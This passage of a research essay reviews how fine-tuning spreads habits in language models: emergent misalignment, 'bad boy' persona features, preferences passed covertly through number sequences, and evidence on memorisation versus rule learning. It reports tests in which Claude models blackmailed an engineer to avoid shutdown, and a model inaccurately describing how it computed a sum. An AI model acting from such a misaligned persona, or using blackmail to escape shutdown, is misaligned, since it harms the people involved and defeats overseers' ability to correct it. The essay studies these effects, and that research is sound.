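The scoring is also open to question. A judge model usually rates the answers, and *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B counted as misaligned even after fine-tuning on several harmless datasets. The researchers read the answers and found that the usual method had counted several types of answer as misaligned that don't fit the definition of emergent misalignment.

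### A shift towards another kind of author

The most popular explanation for these effects starts with pretraining. A web corpus has many kinds of author, and a model predicts the next token better if it picks up clues about who is writing. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset may then make one kind of author more likely on every subject. If $a$ and $b$ are two kinds of author and $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ are the training examples, the odds between them would change like this:

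$$\frac{P(a \mid d_1, d_2, \ldots)}{P(b \mid d_1, d_2, \ldots)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} \prod_i \frac{P(d_i \mid a)}{P(d_i \mid b)}$$

Suppose a nineteenth-century naturalist starts out a million times less likely than a modern writer, but is ten times more likely to use each of the old bird names. After six names the odds are even, and after eight they are 100 to 1 in favour of the naturalist. Gradient descent can have a similar result without doing this calculation, because a shift towards the naturalist lowers the loss on every example at once.

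The examples fit the naturalist and a modern writer who uses old names for birds equally well, so the outcome depends on how common each kind of author was in pretraining. Naturalists of the period left plenty of text that combines old bird names with old opinions and old inventions, while modern writers with only this one habit are very rare. The explanation therefore predicts broad changes when the trained habit usually appeared with other habits in the pretraining corpus.

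It also explains the security-course control. Somebody who gives a customer insecure code without saying so is probably careless or malicious, but the examples aren't evidence of bad character when the same code is supplied for a security course.

OpenAI found some support for this explanation in GPT-4o, where one feature of the network's internal activity corresponded to a misaligned persona. OpenAI also fine-tuned o3-mini, a reasoning model. The original model's written reasoning sometimes included references to its role as ChatGPT, while the fine-tuned version's occasionally included descriptions of a "bad boy persona" instead.

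Nadaf tested the explanation more directly. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model processed identical responses twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The difference between its internal states in the two conditions gave a set of directions associated with recklessness. These directions were largely the same across four unrelated subjects, including code and sports.

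Removing these directions from the model's internal state throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. When Nadaf spread the same amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one, broad misalignment increased. The author explanation predicts this, because bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount on one.

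These results have two main weaknesses. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked learning in general. Nadaf also took the directions from a model that had already been post-trained, so they may not come from pretraining.

### Evidence against a complete change of author

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on the subject of the prompt. They took 822 prompts from real conversations and, before any fine-tuning, measured how far the model's internal state on each prompt was from its average state on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, answers to prompts further from the training data were less evil. The average rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were was -0.73 across 12 combinations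 of model and dataset, compared with -0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply replaces one author with another, because the new author should then appear whatever the subject.

The figure of -0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single prompt. It comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, measured at the network layer that gave the best result. Still, distance was related to misbehaviour at many other layers.

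Misalignment also depends on the format of the training data. It fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content. They also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in different fine-tuned models. Models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The similarity between the medical advice and insecure code models was -0.04, so the models did not all share one "evil" direction.

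Finally, Li and colleagues used a prompt to make models play an evil character. The evil answers then did not depend on distance from the training data, and the researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

That conclusion is fair if a persona must be the same for every prompt. But in the mixture of document types used earlier to describe chat style, the probability of each type, $P(s \mid x)$, depended on the prompt. Fine-tuning could raise the probability of a bad author most for prompts that resemble the training data, which would fit both sets of results. This weaker version of the persona explanation predicts much less, because almost any pattern of misbehaviour would be compatible with some change in $P(s \mid x)$.

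### Predicting how far a habit spreads

Measurements of how habits spread may be useful even without an agreed mechanism. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice or flattery about one topic, using many different training settings. They then measured how often the habit appeared on that topic and on others. For a given pair of topics, the results for all five models fell close to a single curve:

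$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ are the shares of answers that show the habit on each topic, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share to a position on the normal bell curve. If $\alpha$ were -1 and $\beta$ were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of questions on the trained topic would give them to 16% of questions on the other topic. If the share on the trained topic rose to 90%, the share on the other would rise to 41%.

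When the researchers fitted this relationship to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth, it explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. In one exception, OLMo 3's slope for medical questions after training on advice about extreme sports was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the curve, so a setting that reduced the spread also weakened the habit on the trained topic. Training only certain layers changed the slope. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The same examples can therefore have broad or narrow effects depending on which parameters are trained, which is further evidence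 that behaviour depends on more than the data. The choice of layers made little difference for flattery, which spread almost completely.

Researchers must estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each pair of topics by training models and testing them on both topics. The method can therefore extrapolate from known cases, but it would not have predicted that training on bird names would affect answers about inventions. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) says that forecasts of this kind still rely on heuristics from past experiments.

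A habit learned under one system prompt can also appear under others, as the goblin habit did. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this by fine-tuning 120 models. Each learned one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some more unusual prompts mostly appeared only under those prompts. The more a prompt moved the model's internal state away from its default, the less the habit spread. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

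To test whether this relationship was causal, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond to a "playful" system prompt as it did to no system prompt. They then trained it to flatter users under the playful prompt. The difference in flattery between this prompt and others was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26.0 without the first stage. However, a similar first stage that hardly changed the distance from the default still reduced the difference to 16.9 points, so some of the drop may have come from the extra training.

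### Preferences passed on through numbers

A person could recognise clues to the author in old bird names or insecure code, but in subliminal learning the training data is a list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave one model, called the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it continue number sequences. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, called the student, on those numbers, and the student acquired the preference.

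Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. They told the teacher model to love an animal, such as the wolf, and collected 10,000 completions that contained only three-digit numbers and separators. They then trained a student model on these completions without the instruction. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the share of the student's answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

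The effect depended heavily on the system prompt. With a ChatGPT system prompt in both training and testing, 97.9% of answers mentioned a wolf. When Nief and colleagues trained the student with Qwen's prompt but left it out of the test, only 12.9% did. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional parameters instead of the whole network. The effect was weaker when this set was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters.

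*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) included a control in which the teacher wrote its numbers under a neutral prompt. The control student's internal state hardly moved in the direction associated with the trait, whereas the internal states of students whose teacher had the trait moved steadily in that direction. Something in the teacher's particular numbers must therefore carry the preference, since training on numbers is not enough by itself.

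### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation based on gradients. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and a small change $\delta$ to the teacher's parameters gives it the trait. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives showing how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

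$$\Delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The second expression can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. If the change affects the outputs used for training, the step points partly towards that change, whatever those outputs are about.

For example, a model might have only two parameters, $u$ and $v$, both starting at 0. Its preference for wolves is $u$, and its output on number prompts is $u + v$. Training the teacher to prefer wolves raises its $u$ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student that learns to match this output raises both parameters equally, to 0.5 each, so it acquires half of the teacher's preference without any training on wolves. A student with a different design might compute its number output as $v - u$. Matching the same teacher would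 then move its $u$ to -0.5, lowering its preference for wolves below where it started.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a simple demonstration with a digit classifier. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits and also has extra outputs that play no part in the task. A student network with the same starting parameters trains only to copy these extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student then recognises real digits much better than chance, although it never trained on images of digits.

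The guarantee covers only a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result near the shared starting point, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that later steps may not keep pointing towards the teacher.

The argument also doesn't strictly apply to Nief and colleagues' experiment or to most of Blank and colleagues' experiments, because the teacher in them is the original model with an added system prompt. Its parameters haven't changed, so $\delta$ is zero. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for this case. They found that the prompt has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal state, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers.

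This explanation predicts which preferences will transfer. If adding the vector directly to a model doesn't make it prefer an animal, training on the teacher's numbers shouldn't either. Neither method worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Across the 16 animals tested in Qwen, the rank correlation between the effect of adding the vector and the effect of training on the numbers was 0.75.

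### Transfer between different models

Both explanations imply that a preference should pass easily between copies of one model and poorly between different models, because the same parameter change or internal vector has different effects in different networks. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, for which several versions exist with different random starting weights or pretraining data. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the target animal more than every control student did:

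| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
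| OLMo, different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was by far the strongest between copies of the same model, as predicted. But it also occurred more often than chance would explain between models with different starting weights and different pretraining data. Transfer between these different models was usually weak, and the medians overstate it because they leave out the runs that didn't beat every control.

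The OLMo results also show that sharing random weights before pretraining may not help much. Two models that start with the same weights but train on different corpora end up with different parameters, and the gradient argument applies only if the parameters match when fine-tuning starts.

Number frequencies alone may explain some of the transfer. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's completions, then made new sequences by drawing every number at random in those proportions. When the student was a copy of the teacher, training on these sequences preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the training text destroys the signal, which suggests that order and exact wording matter more. The difference in results may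 come from the models, since the earlier experiments used instruction-tuned models and Tang and colleagues used base models.

Tang and colleagues also transferred a preference in a small Pythia model by training all of its parameters with plain gradient descent. LoRA is therefore not essential, as Nief and colleagues had concluded, and neither is the more elaborate optimiser that Blank and colleagues thought necessary.

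### Teaching good conduct indirectly

Developers would like good behaviour to spread just as widely. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this with older versions of Anthropic's Claude. They tested the models in fictional situations where they could do something unethical to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 directly on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and expanding the rewritten set to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

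A dataset of advice conversations achieved the same result with only 3 million tokens. In these conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model advises them, but it has no tools and no decision of its own to make. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit than the models trained on situations like those in the test.

The advice format alone can't explain this success. In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, not much lower than the original 22%. The advice was also more closely related to the test than bird names are to telegraphs, since the advice and the test both concern whether to break a rule or get around oversight to reach a goal.

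Kutasov and colleagues' explanation for the original misbehaviour resembles the author-shift account. They think that because Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, the model fell back on pretraining in an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and continued it as science fiction about AI often does. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

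The researchers therefore tried changing what the model had learned about AIs in general. They trained a base model on generated documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, and then on ordinary chats. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results support the idea that text about AIs affects how a model behaves, but the researchers didn't remove science fiction from the pretraining corpus to test its effect.

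Anthropic describes a related method, Model Spec Midtraining, which teaches a model the contents of the document that sets out its intended behaviour. The company says this improves how the model generalises from later alignment training.

Good behaviour doesn't always spread this well. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on situations like those in a test can suppress misbehaviour there but may not generalise to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations similar to the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations unlike its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on situations similar to the test. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

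The bird-name and insecure-code experiments may also make the effects of small datasets seem broader than they usually are. Researchers are more likely to publish a surprising side effect than a fine-tuning run that changed only what they intended.

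## What outputs can and cannot show about learning

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose the training data and compared the result with a control model. Most people who argue about how a language model learned have only its answers to go on. They see a model solve a hard problem and conclude that it understood the rule, or they see it repeat a sentence from the web and conclude that it only copied. Both conclusions rely on the same argument, in which M stands for some way of learning:

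1. The model's output is what a learner of kind M would produce.
2. Only a learner of kind M would produce it.
3. So the model learned in way M.

It is usually easy to check that a particular way of learning would produce the output, but much harder to show that no other way would, because that means ruling out every alternative, including ones nobody has thought of.

Suppose R is a rival way of learning. Seeing the output $o$ multiplies the odds of M against R by

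$$\frac{P(o \mid M)}{P(o \mid R)}$$

The word "only" means that the denominator is zero, so R would never produce the output. If R would produce the same output just as often, the ratio is 1, and the output is not evidence for either, however impressive it looks.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, found a case like this in BLiMP, a widely used grammar test. BLiMP pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Some pairs test whether verbs agree with their subjects, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes." In all of these, the subject is the first noun. A learner could therefore get every pair right either by working out the structure of the sentence or by making the verb agree with the first noun. A sentence such as "Behind the houses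 the garden is empty", where the first noun is not the subject, would distinguish the two.

The conclusion that a model only copied has the same weakness. A word-for-word match with a web page doesn't prove copying, because models can also complete some long passages that researchers have removed from the training data. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) point out in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* that a sequence from the training data may also be predictable from general patterns. A model that completes "7 × 8 =" with "56" could be recalling the sequence or applying a general pattern. A new output doesn't rule out copying either, since one of the historical models tested on Python solved a problem by copying a function from the prompt and changing one sign.

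Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree, so a model can capture some regularities of a subject compactly and miss others. On that view, success or failure on one task doesn't settle how the model handles the rest of the subject. Freeborn notes that when models do some hard tasks better than people but fail at easy ones, some people commonly take the successes as a sign of genuine understanding, while others take the failures as a sign that the model has none.

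### Language models and human language learning

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with biases specific to language, because they hear too little of it to work out its grammar otherwise. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. For example, to turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, a child has to move the main auxiliary verb, "will", and not the first one, "did". *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children show which rule is right. Children nevertheless follow the right one consistently by about age four and a half.

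Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that language models learned grammar by predicting text, without any of the principles that Chomsky's followers considered necessary. A single system that learns English grammar with no grammatical principles built in would show that such learning is possible, provided that it couldn't pass the tests of grammar by using a shortcut. It wouldn't show that children learn this way, because a child could learn the same grammar differently.

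Kodner and colleagues, replying to an earlier version of Piantadosi's chapter, borrow an example of two clocks that look identical and keep the same time, although one is digital and the other analogue. Knowing how one works would not tell an observer how the other does. They also list known differences between models and people. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 also has exact access to about 2,000 tokens of preceding text, which no human working memory can match.

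They also reject the idea that neural networks are blank slates. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained several kinds of network on a small dataset that fitted two rules equally well, one based on hierarchical structure and one on linear order. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, inferred the hierarchical rule, while some other networks inferred the linear one. Since the data was the same, the difference came from the architecture. Piantadosi agrees that every model has biases, so the two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest, but they still disagree about whether a learner's biases have to be about grammar.

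Mistakes can sometimes distinguish two ways of learning that produce the same correct answers. Children apply a regular pattern to an irregular verb, as in "feeled", in about 5–10% of cases. They rarely do the reverse, as in "wang" for the past tense of "wing". Kodner and colleagues report that neural networks trained to inflect verbs had still not reproduced this imbalance. This is good evidence that those networks don't learn verb endings as children do, but it isn't evidence that networks can't learn them.

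Piantadosi concedes that language models have trained on at least a few thousand times as much language as a child hears, but predicts that small changes to their architecture will let them learn from far less. Kodner and colleagues doubted that developers would pursue this. Yang and colleagues have since trained models on 10 to 100 million words and tested them on four grammatical patterns that linguists often cite as too rare in the input to learn. The smaller corpora were mostly transcribed speech. Models did better than chance after only 10 million words, but as the amount of text grew, they improved less efficiently than children do. Adding biases inspired by human cognition improved their grammar overall but did not consistently help with these four patterns. The results are evidence that a learner can pick up such patterns without inborn grammar, but also that current models don't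 learn them the way children do.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend a position between these two. They accept that matching human behaviour doesn't show that a model uses the same procedure as a person, but think the differences are informative too. Dolphin scientists studying how to catch prey would learn a lot if they could examine the brains of sharks, even though dolphins hunt by echolocation and sharks can sense electric fields.

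### Impossible languages

Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease, and so can't explain why human languages are the way they are. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by altering a corpus of English in various ways and training a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each version. They repeated every run with five random seeds and compared how well the models predicted new text in their own language:

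| Change to the English text | Difficulty compared with the unaltered or nearest English-like version |
|---|---|
| Random order, different for every sentence | Much harder |
| Scrambled order, fixed for each sentence length | Harder |
| Scrambled within windows of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Harder, but less so for small windows |
| All or part of each sentence reversed | Slightly harder |
| Marker for a verb's number and tense moved four tokens or words later | Almost the same |

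Part of this ordering would hold for any learner. If $f$ is a rearrangement that can be undone, such as reversing a sentence, then

$$H(f(X)) = H(X)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or average unpredictability, of whole sentences. A perfect learner would predict reversed English as well as ordinary English, so any gap in loss comes from the learner's biases. A random shuffle can't be undone. Ten different words can appear in about 3.6 million orders, which can add up to 21.8 bits of unpredictability that no learner could avoid. GPT-2's difficulty with random word order is therefore no evidence of a bias it shares with people.

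Bowers and Mitchell (2025) make a similar objection in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. They add that the fixed scrambles were hard because a model had to learn a different word order for every sentence length. GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, which they argue is enough to show that it lacks human biases.

Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the original study, reply that every altered language was harder to learn than its English control, though sometimes only slightly. They also question whether people are limited to learning possible languages. In a 2003 experiment, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

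*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) extended the tests to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. GPT-2 learned the real language better than the altered version in only 28 of 54 comparisons, which is about chance ($p = 0.892$). It learned the real language better in eight of nine cases when the altered version swapped tokens in neighbouring pairs, but in only two of nine when the altered version was a full reversal.

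The count gives a tiny gap the same weight as a large one, and several of the comparisons are not independent because they share a baseline. Ziv and colleagues also used a different tokenizer and different training settings from Kallini and colleagues. They acknowledge that these choices could have changed the results, but argue that a real preference shouldn't depend on them. That is reasonable if the preference is supposed to explain why no human language has certain features, but a weak preference could still exist.

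How researchers measure difficulty also matters. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) built artificial languages out of six symbols, interleaving $k+1$ independent streams so that the previous $k$ symbols carry no information about the next one. The interleaving is like people taking turns to say one word each. In the control languages, the same streams came one after another, so the total entropy was identical.

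GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible loss on every language, but it took longer when useful information was further away. Testing only the finished models would not have shown this preference for nearby information. A model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides learned the interleaved languages as easily as the controls. The preference may therefore come from predicting text from left to right, although the two models also differ in other ways.

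There is little human evidence to compare these results with. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) notes that raising children on impossible languages would be deeply unethical, and that adults in laboratory experiments can't avoid the influence of languages they already speak. Even if a model had more difficulty learning every impossible language than possible ones, it would share a preference with people but might not learn the way they do.

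### Reasoning on unfamiliar versions of a task

The same dispute arose over reasoning when GPT-4 was new. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places. It got 51% of messages right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same for both.

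In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, where 15 + 16 is 32 instead of 31. GPT-4 and other models did much worse than on the usual versions but still solved some of the altered tasks.

Such results show that success depended on how common the task or answer was. Many readers concluded that models recite and don't reason, but a model that applies a rule imperfectly could produce the same pattern. If it decodes each letter correctly 99% of the time, it will get every letter of a 60-letter message right only 55% of the time. If it also favoured likely sentences, it would correct some of its errors in ordinary messages and introduce new ones in unusual messages, so its answers would depend on both the rule and how common the message was.

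These scores are now out of date. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but its results still depended somewhat on how likely the answer was. In 2026, Futrell and Mahowald tried a prompt, taken from an earlier critique of language models, that introduces the made-up word "glart" and asks whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. The latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude gave excellent answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 also explained how the answer would change if the new verb took its subject and object the other way round.

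Futrell and Mahowald don't recommend judging models by single prompts. A good score on a well-known altered task is also hard to interpret, because a model's developers may have trained it on similar tasks after the test appeared. Success on the altered task could then reflect either general ability or familiarity with similar examples, just as it could on the original.

### German articles

Looking inside a model can help when its answers fit both a rule and rote learning. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, studied the German words for "the", which depend on a noun's gender and its role in the sentence:

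| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | der | das | die |
| Accusative | den | das | die |
| Dative | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive | des | des | der |

The German article "der" marks a masculine subject in "der Hund schläft" (the dog sleeps) and a feminine dative noun in "mit der Katze" (with the cat). A model that follows the rules of gender and case should distinguish the two uses, but one that has memorised associations between words may not.

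Drechsel and colleagues studied six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. For each model, they looked for a change in the parameters that would shift it from one article to another in a single grammatical setting, and their method penalised changes in other settings. They then applied the change and checked where else the probabilities moved. In GermanBERT, they used only feminine nouns to learn a change that shifted the genitive "der" towards "die". This change raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points for feminine genitives and by 0.66 points for singular masculine subjects, where "die" is never correct. No rule of German grammar connects these two settings, but both normally use "der".

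Changes involving the same two articles relied on many of the same parameters. Averaged over the models, the overlap among the 1,000 most important parameters reached 75–90%, depending on the pair of articles. It was 38.9% in a control group involving different articles. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models at least partly memorise and don't rely purely on a rule.

The overlap is weaker evidence of rote learning than the spillover, because a model that chose articles by a perfect rule would still have to produce the word "der" and could use the same parameters for that step whatever the grammatical reason. The effects were small, usually below one percentage point, because the researchers used only changes that left the models' general performance almost intact. The method searches for a single direction of change, so it could miss a rule spread across the network in a more complicated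 way. The largest model, from the LLaMA family, showed less spillover, which may mean that bigger models rely less on rote learning.

Some of the changes spread along gender or case as a rule would predict, so these results don't support the conclusion that the models only memorised, either. A single model's answers can depend on both memorisation and rules.

### When a model fails to answer

A wrong answer also doesn't show that a fact was missing from the training data, because a model can store a fact and fail to retrieve it. The reversal curse is one example, and talkie's much better recall after tuning is another.

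A model's failure to answer correctly about an event may be only weak evidence that the event came after its cutoff. In Luo and colleagues' test, talkie's base version failed by the relaxed standard on 91.2% of events from before its cutoff and 99.7% of later ones. By the odds formula, a failure therefore multiplies the odds that an event falls within the corpus's period by 0.912/0.997, or 0.91, which hardly changes them. A correct answer multiplies them by about 29. After tuning, the factor for a failure is 0.47, so a failure is somewhat more informative but still far from conclusive.

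A model's inability to recite a novel doesn't show that the novel was missing from its training data. Meta trained Llama models on *Sandman Slim*, yet researchers could extract almost none of it. A refusal or an "I don't know" is even weaker evidence, because post-training can teach a model to respond that way to questions it could have answered.

### A model's account of its own training

Ordinary training doesn't give a model a record of where it learned something. Each step adjusts parameters that the model also uses for everything else, and nothing stores which document caused which adjustment. When a model says that it read something on Wikipedia, it is predicting a plausible answer, as it does for any other question. Wikipedia is a likely answer because people often name it as a source, but it makes up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus.

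A model's statements about its own training can also come from post-training. Developers may include examples of how the model should describe itself, and an assistant trained on another company's outputs may learn that company's description. Such a statement may be accurate, but only because somebody wrote it into the data.

Models can even give a wrong account of how they have just done a calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. Futrell and Mahowald raise the related possibility that a model uses an entirely different system to answer questions about the grammar of sentences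 than it uses to write them.

A self-report can still help researchers decide what to check. If it names a particular book and the corpus is open, they can search the corpus for that book, then retrain the model without it to test whether it mattered. The evidence comes from the search and the retraining, not from the self-report.

### Removing the evidence from the corpus

Researchers can distinguish rule learning from copying by removing the examples a model could copy from its training data. Misra and Mahowald did this in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) with phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which the singular "a" comes before a plural noun. They removed sentences with this construction from a corpus about as large as a child's experience of language, then trained models from scratch on the rest.

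Models trained on text with phrases like "a beautiful five days" filtered out still gave such phrases a higher probability than scrambled versions such as "beautiful a five days". They did worse when the training text also lacked related constructions, such as "a few days". So the models had learned something about the rare pattern from more common ones. If the filter caught every example of the rare pattern, copying whole examples could not explain this result.

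Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the method to many constructions in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. For each construction, they trained models on a corpus without it and tested them on sentences that used it. The models did surprisingly well. Transformers predicted ordinary text better than LSTMs, an older type of network, but the two generalised about equally well to the missing constructions.

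These experiments can rule out direct copying of the missing construction, but not every kind of shortcut. A model might prefer "a beautiful five days" because it has learned a grammatical rule, or because each pair of neighbouring words is familiar. Telling these explanations apart requires more filtered corpora or better test sentences. Yang and colleagues also note that researchers have usually used text written for adults, or have not tested the constructions at the centre of the debate about how children learn language. They varied the amount of direct evidence in the corpus and found that neither this nor the total amount of text explained why children learn more efficiently than models.

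Retraining experiments are expensive, so researchers have mostly run them on small models, and only a few companies could repeat them on a frontier model.

### Training trajectories and internal states

Saved versions of a model from different points in training can reveal how it arrived at an answer. Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on an invented language with exactly two million possible sentences. A model that had learned the grammar perfectly, but remembered no particular sentence, would need

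$$\log_2(2 \times 10^6) \approx 20.9 \text{ bits}$$

to encode each one, compared with 35.4 bits for uniform guessing. Needing fewer than 20.9 bits for the training sentences would mean that the model had also stored something about those sentences.

Early in training, the number of bits the models needed to encode a sentence fell towards 20.9, for both training sentences and new ones. The smallest model stayed near that figure. The larger models then encoded the training sentences in fewer bits but got worse at encoding new ones, so they generalised first and memorised later. A test at the end of training would have found the memorisation but not shown that generalisation came first.

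That order isn't universal. In an effect called grokking, networks first memorise their training examples and only much later begin to solve new ones. Wang and colleagues' models also trained repeatedly on a small dataset, for up to a million steps, whereas a large language model may see most documents only once or a few times.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied both how a model changed during training and how it worked internally. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers and replaced 5% of the answers with random wrong ones, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. No rule leads to 7143, so a model that gives this answer must have memorised it. The researchers focused on the first digit of each answer.

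After 4,000 steps, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, even though the training data contained only wrong answers to them. After about 5,000 steps, it began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end of training, it repeated the wrong digits almost perfectly and still solved new sums.

The researchers then read off the digit that each layer of the finished model favoured. On mislabelled sums, the third of the four layers favoured the correct digit about half the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. The last layer almost always favoured the memorised digit. So the model was still calculating when it gave a memorised answer.

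In a second task, memorised answers also seemed to depend on the calculation. The model had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", which requires working out who the mentor is. Some of the training answers were again wrong. When Du and colleagues removed information about the mentor from the model's internal state, the model also became worse at repeating the wrong answers it had memorised, although a simple lookup from question to answer would not have needed that information.

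So even when we know a model copied, the claim that it only copied can be false. The experiment used tiny models and clean, artificial tasks in which the researchers knew what the intermediate steps should be. Finding such steps inside a large model that writes an essay is much harder because nobody knows which steps to look for. Reading information from an internal state also doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Du and colleagues removed some of that information and checked the effect.

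### A proof that no corpus contained

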